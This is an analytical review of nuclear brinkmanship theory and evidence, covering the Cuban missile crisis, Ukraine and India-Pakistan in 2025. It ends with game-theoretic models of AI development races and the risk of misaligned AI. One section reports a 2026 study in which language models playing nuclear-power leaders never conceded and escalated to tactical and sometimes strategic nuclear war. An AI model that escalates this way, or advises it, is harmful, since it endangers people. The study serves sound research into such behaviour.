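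A government can increase the danger when it tries to appear threatening. In October 1969, Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace to suggest that he was preparing for war. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two of the planes flew so close together that a classified Air Force report called the operation unsafe.

Pauly and McDermott argue that research on accidents, including Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), does not explain the leader's choice of how to respond. Even an accidental nuclear explosion leads to nuclear war only if the other side responds with nuclear weapons. A false alarm comes closest to explaining why a leader would do so, because a leader who believes that missiles are already on their way may think the war has begun.

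### Subordinates who act on their own

Someone other than the leader may make the decision. Some governments give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and any of them might panic or misjudge. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission.

Most of the other evidence concerns conventional forces. In September 1944, Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, received clear instructions to concentrate on German oil and transport. He kept bombing cities, and only 6 percent of the bombs his force dropped the next month were aimed at oil targets. Indian commanders in Kashmir have started skirmishes with Pakistani troops without approval from New Delhi. These cases show that officers sometimes exceed their orders. They are weaker evidence that an officer would start a nuclear war, and leaders have generally resisted handing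 over control of nuclear weapons.

### Attacks that threaten nuclear forces

Barry Posen, in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), studied how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it. An air campaign might destroy radars and bases that the enemy uses for both conventional and nuclear operations. If the enemy's leaders see their ability to retaliate shrinking and can't tell whether the attacker means to disarm them, they may use their nuclear weapons while they still have them. Posen thought leaders were very likely to respond to such attacks, but acknowledged that some might ignore the losses.

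This source of risk fits Powell's 2015 model well, because a larger operation is likely to hit more of what the enemy needs for retaliation. At least one president tried to use such a risk. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy wrote to NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, that the Soviet government had to see that the alliance would fight at lower levels, and so recognize the danger of nuclear war. He admitted in the same letter that the Allies only partly controlled when and how nuclear weapons would be used, because NATO's actions might provoke a pre-emptive attack.

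### Trachtenberg's objection

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name, begins with Marc Trachtenberg's objection, published at the end of the Cold War, that the idea of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on one episode, the crisis of July 1914. In the familiar account, military plans took control away from Europe's statesmen and forced them into a war that none of them had chosen.

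Trachtenberg found remarkably little evidence that leaders lost control of events in 1914. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up the search for peace after weeks of stressful negotiation and chose to let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called "only an abdication of control". Trachtenberg also thought it dangerous to blame impersonal forces, because leaders are more careful when they expect history to hold them responsible. Other scholars have disputed his reading of 1914.

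If he is right, anyone who threatens that events may get out of hand can no longer cite the best-known example. But Bethmann's decision shows that a leader who doesn't want a general war may stop trying to prevent one, which an opponent has good reason to fear. Bethmann could still hope to win, though, and it is harder to know whether a leader would do the same when war meant near-certain destruction.

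### Chance that enters through choice

Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders keep the power to choose, and argue that the choice itself is a source of chance. They describe three mechanisms:

- After an accident, a leader has to decide how to respond.
- A leader may lack self-control, and choose war out of panic or rage. The authors also put false alarms and misread intentions here, because the leader still chooses, but on bad information.
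- A leader may lack control of others. A subordinate may act alone, or a limited war may cross a line that the adversary considers intolerable, which leaves the next decision to the adversary.

They redraw Schelling's slope as a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and has to decide whether to climb back up or go further down.

Their evidence for the second mechanism comes largely from experimental psychology. Angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, while frightened people are more cautious. Diplomats have sometimes used anger as a threat. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, against sending troops to the region. Dobrynin replied that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops".

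Pretending to lack self-control is harder. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was too obsessed with Communism to restrain himself. Nguyen Co Thach, a Vietnamese diplomat involved in the negotiations, later said that his government did not believe the act, because American troops were already withdrawing and Nixon had less and less force to threaten them with.

Pauly and McDermott exaggerate how far this departs from Schelling, whom they accuse of removing human beings from the decision. Schelling listed panic and madness among the ways a war might start. Janice Gross Stein, a contributor to the roundtable, quotes him on why a government's response is unpredictable: "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves." Pauly and McDermott add an explanation of how that surprise might happen.

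Hymans and colleagues accepted much of this but doubted how useful it would be for coercion. Marika Landau-Wells stressed that a threat works through its target's beliefs, so a leader's capacity for rage gives no leverage over an opponent who doesn't imagine it. Stein argued that leaders may discover their preferences only when they have to choose, and that Russian leaders facing a sudden defeat in Ukraine might panic, which could lead them to escalate or to seek a settlement.

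Joshua Rovner went furthest, suggesting that threats that leave something to chance may be neither effective nor very dangerous, because leaders have a special fear of nuclear weapons. No nuclear war has happened in about eight decades of rivalry. Leaders tend to think their adversaries are more united and disciplined than they really are, so they are slow to believe that an adversary will lose control. If they do come to think its leader is mad, they have little reason to concede, because a madman might attack anyway. Relying on vague dangers also suggests that a government is unwilling to make a clear threat.

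That record counts against a large risk of war in every crisis, but it is compatible with a small risk in each, or with a large one in a few. Pauly and McDermott count about twenty nuclear crises. If each had carried an independent 2 percent risk of war, the chance of getting through all twenty without war would have been about 67 percent. At 10 percent each, it would have been about 12 percent. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that emotion may limit coercion, and called the net effect unclear. They also left open how a leader who seems out of control can reassure an opponent that conceding will end the danger.

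### Whether a chosen risk is still credible

If a blockade has a 20 percent chance of causing a serious incident, and an incident has a 10 percent chance of leading someone to order a nuclear launch, the shared risk is 2 percent. That is enough to make an opponent who will accept at most a 1 percent risk give way. But if everyone were certain to stay calm and well informed, the second figure would be zero, and so would the shared risk, however many ships collided. Powell made this point in 1985, and pointing to accidents alone does not answer it.

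A risk that depends on someone's choice can still solve the credibility problem. A state can make the threat without claiming that it would choose war, as long as it can't guarantee that nobody will. No government can prove how its leaders would behave in conditions they have never faced.

Some sources of uncontrolled risk are more convincing than others. A false alarm can cause a war that no leader was willing to start, because it can make a leader believe that one has already begun. A subordinate's decision doesn't depend on the leader's will. Emotion is the least convincing source, since an opponent may expect the leader to calm down.

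A leader who can't imagine Rovner's disciplined adversary losing control may still worry about his own radar crews and commanders. Robert Jervis, whom Pauly and McDermott cite, observed that leaders who overestimate the other side's unity are well aware of the divisions on their own. The unauthorized attack on the U-2 over Cuba gave Khrushchev reason to worry about his own forces, whatever he thought of American discipline.

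Landau-Wells objected that the risk of a mechanical failure exists with or without a threat, so a state can't use it to coerce anyone. This is true of the everyday risk, but not of the extra risk that alerts create during a crisis.

### Why only some crises are brinkmanship

If the uncontrolled risk varies with command arrangements and military plans, some crises will contain much less of it than others. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* classifies crises by two features. The first is whether either side has an incentive, recognized by at least one leader, to use nuclear weapons first. This incentive can arise because one side lacks a secure second-strike capability, or because its military posture relies on threatening first use. The second is whether leaders can control escalation. This depends on who has authority to launch, how clear each side's red lines are, whether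 conventional operations would threaten nuclear forces, and how well the two governments can communicate. Leaders who have this control could still deliberately escalate, step by step, to a nuclear strike.

| | Escalation is controllable | Escalation is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little incentive for first use** | Stability-instability (Doklam, 2017) | Brinkmanship (Cuba, 1962) |
| **Incentive for first use** | Staircase (Kargil, 1999) | Firestorm (a future crisis between the United States and North Korea) |

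In a stability-instability crisis, such as the one between India and China at Doklam, leaders hardly consider nuclear weapons, and conventional strength matters much more. In a staircase crisis, leaders escalate deliberately, and the nuclear balance becomes more important as they approach nuclear use. In a firestorm crisis, nuclear weapons might be among the first weapons used. Bell and Macdonald expect the balance of resolve to decide the outcome only in a brinkmanship crisis. A deliberate first strike would make no sense in such a crisis, so leaders have to rely on the danger that they will lose control of events.

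Bell and Macdonald conclude that the main nuclear danger at Kargil was that Pakistan would deliberately strike first if Indian troops crossed the Line of Control. When India's army chief suggested that he might have to open a second front, the prime minister replied, "but General Sahib, they have a nuclear bomb!" Bell and Macdonald think Pakistan probably had the greater resolve, yet it withdrew because it was losing the conventional fighting.

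Both judgments are open to question. They infer Pakistan's resolve partly from its having started the crisis, but a government may start one because it underestimates the danger. They consider the crisis controllable because India kept tight control of its own weapons, the fighting stayed in a small area, Pakistan's red lines were fairly clear, and the governments had many ways to communicate. But they acknowledge that Pakistan had delegated authority over its nuclear weapons, which made escalation harder to control. An analyst who gave more weight to this delegation could call the same war a firestorm crisis.

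### Nuclear crises between language models

Researchers can't rerun real nuclear crises with different leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six matches against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

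Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from a list of thirty actions ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The list described the actions in words and gave no numbers or rankings.

Payne also added a rule for accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only that model received notice of the accident, so its opponent saw the action with no indication that it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the matches.

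The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each nuclear threshold. Each model has 14 games, counting both sides of the match against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

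Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as choices. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The accidents led to all-out war because the model had already escalated so far, just as Pauly and McDermott's climber falls from a ledge she chose to stand on.

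Eight of the thirty actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action taken was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. After one model took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

The models made no concessions, but this makes them look more stubborn than they were, since a model could also lose by holding back. In matches without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons and lost every time it faced another model. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its matches against the others. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

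These results are weak evidence of how much risk human leaders would accept. The models had no cities or lives to lose, and every match produced a winner, even those that ended in strategic nuclear war. Brinkmanship requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than losing, and the models probably didn't face one. They reasoned about credibility and unpredictability much as Schelling did, but this isn't independent support for him, since they may have learned to do so from texts about nuclear strategy. The simulations are better evidence of what such models might advise a government to do in a crisis. They can't be used to test Rovner's suggestion that fear of nuclear weapons holds human leaders back, because people differ from these models in many ways besides being afraid.

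## What nuclear crises show about resolve and outcomes

To test whether the more resolute side wins a nuclear crisis, researchers would need an independent measure of each side's resolve, which nobody has for any real crisis. They have worked around this in two ways. Some study a single crisis, usually the Cuban missile crisis because its records are unusually good, to see whether leaders' behavior fit the theory of brinkmanship. Others compare many crises to look for something the winners had in common. They have mostly looked at arsenals, which are easier to measure than resolve.

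### The missile crisis as a test

Trachtenberg's three findings about the crisis, which Powell quotes, support the theory, though each could have contradicted it. American officials saw a shared risk of war, accepted some of it and used it to pressure the Soviet Union.

All three findings concern American officials, so they can't show what motivated Khrushchev. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, draw on histories that use Soviet records. They report that on Monday, October 22, before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, resolved not to let the crisis lead to war. By Thursday it was ready to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it also agreed to "look around" for a better deal.

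On Friday Khrushchev offered to settle for the promise not to invade Cuba, but on Saturday he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In between, he had learned that the American navy was letting civilian ships through and that the columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed this exchange in print. In Powell's auction, a state holds out longer when it thinks its opponent is close to quitting, and Khrushchev seems to have concluded that the United States was.

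That same Saturday, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 over Cuba, and Cuban gunners fired on low-flying reconnaissance planes. Khrushchev apparently decided to back down before he received Kennedy's letter demanding an answer within 12 to 24 hours, which suggests that the growing danger moved him more than the final ultimatum did. It is unclear which danger he had in mind, since he also had reason to expect an American invasion that he could not defeat with conventional forces.

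Some of the worst risks in the Cuban missile crisis put no pressure on anyone, so Kennedy and Khrushchev were bargaining over a smaller risk than the one they were running. A Soviet submarine near the blockade line carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. In one account that Dixit and colleagues relate, American planes dropped flares near the surfaced submarine, and its captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered a dive and told his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower ahead of him. He saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain canceled the order. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) likewise treats leaders' manipulation of risk as only a first account of the crisis, and adds organizational failures across many layers of both militaries.

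### A model of the thirteen days

Dixit and colleagues tried to estimate the danger with a game of thirteen steps, one for each day from October 16 to October 28. Each day, both sides choose whether to concede or defy. If only one side concedes, it loses L and the other gains W. If both concede, each gets 0. If both defy, war breaks out with probability pₙ and costs each side its own C. If war doesn't break out, the game continues to the next day.

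The sides can't control pₙ, which is set at 1 percent on the first day and around 20 percent in the middle of the crisis. It rises steeply on October 26 and 27 and reaches 100 percent on October 28, on the assumption that American invasion plans would have gone ahead that day. W and L are 1 for both sides. Each side knows its own C, but knows only that its opponent's C is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

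In equilibrium, each day has a threshold Cₙ, and a side gives in that day if its own C is higher. The sides that fear war most leave first. On the last day, a side exactly at the threshold does equally well by conceding and by defying, which requires

C₁₃ = L + W(C₁₂ − C₁₃)/C₁₃.

When W and L both equal 1, this simplifies to C₁₃ = √C₁₂. If every side with a C above 1.8 has already quit, the threshold on the last day is about 1.34, so only about a quarter of the remaining sides quit that day. The chance that neither side quits is about 56 percent, and war is then certain.

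In the model, the probability of disaster is near 50 percent on the Saturday, and the cumulative probability over the crisis is near 60 percent. These figures apply to a crisis that has gone that far without either side conceding, and few crises would get that far under the model's assumptions. Only sides with a C below 1.8 are left by the last two days, and two sides drawn at random would both be that tough only about 3 percent of the time.

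Dixit and colleagues infer that both governments must have been very hard-line to hold out so long. They also allow that both may have underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the final two days. Officials' estimates at the time give some support to the second explanation. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Kennedy put it at 20 percent on the day the blockade took effect, and others say he later put it between one in three and even.

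The payoffs also explain much of why the figures are so high. Powell's formula gives a side in this model a resolve of 2/(1 + C). Even the most fearful side, with a C of 10, would accept an 18 percent chance of nuclear war in exchange for certain victory. The tenth of sides with a C below 1 would rather have the war than lose, although brinkmanship requires that war be worse than losing. Dixit and colleagues tried upper limits for C from 5 to 20 and found little change, but none of these versions includes a government that considers nuclear war 200 times as bad as losing the dispute. Such a government would have a resolve of about 1 percent.

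The model's inputs are acknowledged guesses, and its results are meant as rough indications. It is more useful for showing how a crisis can become more dangerous over time, because each day that neither side backs down leaves a tougher pair of opponents facing a higher risk. But the model leaves out compromise. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so calling the result an American victory takes some judgment.

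### Whether the larger arsenal wins

Ellsberg and his superiors had thought the risk was low because American nuclear superiority was so great that any rational Soviet leader would have to back down. American reconnaissance had found only four operational intercontinental missiles in the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg (1985), in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis*, also concluded that the strategic balance mattered in 1962, but warned that this reveals little about basic issues of policy. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, draw the opposite lesson from the crisis, arguing that Kennedy himself concluded at the moment of greatest danger that superiority was "a fool's gambit".

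The Cuban missile crisis alone can't show whether nuclear superiority helps a state win, because the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) therefore looked at crises between nuclear-armed states in general. It argued that superiority helps a state win by increasing its resolve. A state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent will accept a greater risk of nuclear war because it can expect to suffer less in one, perhaps by destroying some of the opponent's weapons before they are launched.

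Kroenig's argument depends on superiority reducing a state's losses in a nuclear war, and Powell's formula can be used to estimate how much this might raise the state's resolve. A state that gains 10 by winning, loses 5 by submitting and loses 140 in a nuclear war has a resolve of 10 percent. If superiority reduced the loss from war to 100, its resolve would rise to about 13.6 percent. If it reduced the loss only to 130, as seems more likely when the opponent has a secure second-strike capability, resolve would rise to just 10.7 percent.

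In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), part of an exchange with his critics, Kroenig reports that states with nuclear superiority achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time and inferior states 15 percent. His data cover 20 crises, and he counted each side separately. The two figures don't add up to 100 percent because both sides can fail, and occasionally both succeed.

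A later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, uses 52 such observations and describes superior states as over ten times more likely to succeed. The 2013 percentages differ by a factor of only about 3.5, so the larger figure probably reflects the statistical model as well as the raw data.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), published in the same issue. They studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Their dataset, known as MCT, defines these as demands to change the status quo that a state backed with the threat of military force. Nuclear states got their way about one time in five, while other states did so nearly one time in three.

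Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that a compellent threat works best when the threatener could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because a state can't easily use them to take and keep territory, and using them to punish an opponent would do enormous damage to the state's own interests. In their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, they added evidence from territorial disputes and individual crises, and again concluded that nuclear weapons are much more useful for defense than for coercion.

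The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state's demands succeed against any opponent. Kroenig asks whether having more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent helps, and he counts successful resistance as well as successful demands. Nuclear weapons could add little to most threats, and a larger arsenal could still give some advantage in the rare crises between nuclear powers.

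### The exchange between the two sides

Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that superior states achieved their goals in only about half of Kroenig's crises. Kroenig replied that inferior states succeeded much less often. They also objected that he had multiplied his observations by counting participants rather than crises. He answered that this was standard practice and that the pattern remained when he counted crises. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 percent.

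This answers the charge that the pattern comes from double counting, but it also shows how little evidence there is, since the percentages represent only 11 crises and 4 crises. If another researcher judged that the superior side had failed in three of the 11, the first figure would fall from 55 to 40 percent. Researchers could disagree in this way about an outcome like Cuba, where both sides made concessions.

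A third objection, concerning allies, was that Kroenig's result lost statistical significance when Sechser and Fuhrmann credited each state with the combined arsenals of its formal allies. Kroenig thought this made no sense in the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling the United States, which then pressed them to withdraw. He preferred to leave out states with a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that his main findings held when he did. His case against pooling arsenals is persuasive for Suez, but in some other crises an opponent would have been foolish to ignore American weapons.

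Kroenig in turn doubted some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results. He said their appendix showed that compellent threats were less likely to succeed when made by states with an advantage in conventional forces, and more likely to succeed against nuclear-armed targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that weak states have good reasons to resist powerful ones, such as building a reputation or pleasing their own public. Kroenig answered that this didn't explain why weak states would be better at making threats than strong ones.

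They also disagreed about whether to separate compellence from deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann thought Kroenig's data unsuited to their question because he had mixed the two. He replied that even the Cuban crisis is hard to classify, since it depends on whether the status quo is the situation just before or just after the missiles arrived. Ruiz and Preble also draw the distinction, arguing that the case for superiority confuses weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe with tools for extracting concessions. Kroenig is right that some cases are ambiguous, but a dataset that combines both kinds of success can't show whether nuclear weapons protect what a state already has better than they win it anything new.

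### Later work

Later studies have not settled the matter. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev attributed Kroenig's finding to forces that can survive an attack rather than to larger ones. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, observed that statistical work on crises, disputes and compellent threats had produced conflicting results, while much of the qualitative literature still found no significant advantage in superiority. Kroenig expanded his case into a book, which an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable describes as a direct answer to Robert Jervis, who had called American nuclear strategy illogical for seeking advantages beyond a secure second strike.

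In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald offer a reason for the disagreement. If nuclear crises follow different logics, the average result depends on which crises researchers include and how they code them. For example, the state with the larger arsenal might win five of ten brinkmanship crises, where only resolve counts, and eight of ten crises in which a deliberate first strike is possible. Its combined win rate would then be 65 percent, which is not accurate for either type of crisis.

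None of this work directly tests whether the more resolute side wins. Kroenig measures arsenals and infers resolve from them. In his data, the side with the larger arsenal was often the United States, which had other advantages, such as wealth, allies and a large navy. Even if the side with the larger arsenal always won, that would not show that resolve was the reason.

### The crises that never happen

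If a clear balance of resolve prevents crises, as Powell's theory predicts, then datasets of crises omit the disputes that such a balance settles, and researchers have little evidence of them.

Suppose there are 100 disputes, and in 60 of them both sides know which is more resolute, so the less resolute side gives way without a crisis. The other 40 become crises, and the more resolute side wins 24 of them. A researcher who could measure resolve perfectly but had data only on crises would find that the more resolute side won 60 percent of the time, although it got its way in 84 percent of all disputes.

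Visible advantages can be even more misleading. Suppose state A has a visible lead of 4 points over state B in factors that increase resolve, such as the size of its arsenal. B also has private determination worth 0, 3 or 6 points, with equal probability. A is more resolute in two cases out of three. But if B stays out of a crisis whenever its private determination is 0, A is more resolute in only half of the crises that occur. A challenger that goes ahead despite an obvious disadvantage probably has some hidden reason for confidence.

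A weak link between resolve and victory in the historical record would therefore not refute the theory. The same reasoning could explain some of what puzzled Kroenig in his critics' results. Powerful states may often get what they want without threatening anyone, so the threats they do make may be aimed at unusually stubborn opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection effects and reported that their main result held, but such tests depend on assumptions about disputes in which no one made a threat.

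Selection also creates a problem for Kroenig. If superiority is easy to see and increases resolve, inferior states should usually avoid challenging superior ones. The strong relationship he finds among the crises that did happen would then need another explanation, such as inferior states misjudging how much the balance mattered. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines who starts crises instead of who wins them. Its results held under several measures of the balance, and it uses them to question the view that nuclear superiority brings meaningful advantages.

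Careless defenders of the theory could use the selection argument to dismiss any evidence against it. To avoid this, they have to say in advance which disputes had a clear balance of resolve, then check whether those disputes produced fewer crises. A series of dangerous crises in which both states knew which of them cared more would be strong evidence against Powell's theory.

### Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine

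When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later, he ordered Russian nuclear forces onto a special alert. American officials saw little change in those forces' activity and did not change their own alert level. They also postponed and later canceled a routine test of an intercontinental missile to avoid a misunderstanding.

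The nuclear danger restrained the United States and its allies. They refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and President Joe Biden said that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. But they still armed Ukraine, sending long-range rocket launchers in 2022 and promising tanks in early 2023. In November 2024, the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Russia responded by loosening its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and firing a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

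Russia therefore had more success in deterring direct intervention than in compelling the West to end its support. This fits the distinction Sechser and Fuhrmann draw, which Ruiz and Preble defended again in 2026. It also fits Powell's 2015 model, in which a state facing a more resolute opponent limits its effort instead of abandoning it. Western governments added weapons in stages and watched how Russia reacted. Each time a warning passed without a nuclear response, they had some reason to think the next step was less dangerous, but no proof that it was safe.

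Most of Russia's threats were statements, which were easy to make and did not by themselves create the kind of danger that Schelling's strategy requires. The fighting did create such danger, but much of it came from the actions of Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and more at stake than anyone else. Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after Russia had claimed to annex the region around it. They entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bases that housed Russia's long-range bombers. The two-sided models do not include a third state that can raise the shared risk against the wishes of its own supporters.

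### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant camps, and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down some of the Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losses without giving a number.

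Both sides then raised the risk. They exchanged drone attacks and artillery fire, and on May 10 India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's army headquarters. Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. That morning, Pakistani media reported that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister soon denied that it had met. The fighting stopped the same day, after American officials urged both governments to end it.

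Pakistan seems to have used the reported meeting to remind India and the United States that events might get out of hand, and the quick denial to keep that from happening. It may also have been speaking to its own public. India held back too, striking militant camps first and relying on missiles and drones instead of sending troops across the border. This gave it the kind of limited military option that Bowen found it had lacked in 2002.

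Having such an option did not give India a clear victory. India wanted Pakistan to end its support for militants, but there was no obvious point during the air strikes at which Pakistan would have complied, and the ceasefire included no promise to end that support. Both governments could claim victory at home. Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared afterward that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and Pakistan celebrated the aircraft it had shot down. A researcher adding the crisis to Kroenig's data could defend counting both sides as successful, because each showed that it would strike back, or both as failures, because neither changed the other's policy.

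## Models of AI races in which speed raises the risk of catastrophe

Companies and governments that race to build advanced AI have to trade speed against safety. Testing a system, studying its behavior and delaying its release use time, staff and computing power that could go toward getting ahead. A developer that skimps on these precautions moves faster but is more likely to produce misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If the system is powerful enough, it could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including the rivals that lost the race.

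A nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy, and the state that builds it has to fear the enemy's response. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with an AI system that escapes control, which threatens both its developer and the rival. Physicists briefly considered a danger of this kind during the Manhattan Project, when Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lists fear of a German bomb among the reasons the project put speed first.

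The racing risk, q, is the probability of an AI catastrophe if both rivals race. The yielding risk, q′, is the probability if one yields and the other continues alone. If q′ is as high as q, a state that yields gives up the prize and is no safer. Researchers who model AI races disagree largely because they make different assumptions about q′, or about whether the rival would continue.

### Safety as a handicap

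Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first such model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the two-rival version, each rival has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the rival with the higher performance always wins. The winner deploys its AI, which is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Each rival values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and the other's safe victory at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

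When both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's equilibrium safety level is Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − η) times that. If Δ is 0.3 and η is 0.5, the leader chooses 60 percent and the laggard 30 percent, so the leader only just wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. The laggard could win by cutting its safety slightly further, but a victory that is 30 percent safe is worth 0.3 to it, the same as the leader's 60 percent safe victory, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would want to overtake it. When the two are equally capable, both abandon all safety and catastrophe is certain.

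More information can therefore make the race more dangerous. The table uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas for this case, with capabilities between 0 and 3 and η set to 1, which means each side gets nothing if a rival wins.

| What each side knows | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither side's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 15% |
| Both capabilities | 30% |

A side that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it takes full precautions. A side that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if it is strong, even if its rival happens to be just as strong. When both capabilities are public, rivals with similar capabilities cut their precautions, however capable they are.

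This result depends on performance deciding the race for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If the rivals' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/[e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20. In most cases, the race becomes more dangerous as m rises, because each cut in safety does more to improve the chance of winning.

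Luck can also reverse the effect of making capabilities public. In a simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an η of 0.9, making both capabilities public was more dangerous than keeping them private only when m was above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing weak laggards that they had little chance of winning outweighed the harm of showing close rivals how close they were.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so openness might have prevented some of the rush. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival in space, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program a higher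 priority. These examples show governments speeding up in response to what they believed about a rival. They are weaker evidence about safety because they don't show how much caution either government gave up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for example because both sides test dangerous systems along the way. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In all these versions, each side chooses how careful to be but cannot stay out of the race.

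### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Critics of a pause in AI development often argue that each state would do better to race whatever its rival did. This would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays the other than if both do. In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if not.

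For an AI race, each side ranks the four possible outcomes as follows.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race alone | Both stop |
| Second | Both stop | Race alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Stop alone | Stop alone |

In a stag hunt, the second and third outcomes may also be equally good. A side that was sure its rival had stopped would still want to race in a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides racing is the only equilibrium. In a stag hunt it would rather stop too, which makes both sides stopping a second equilibrium.

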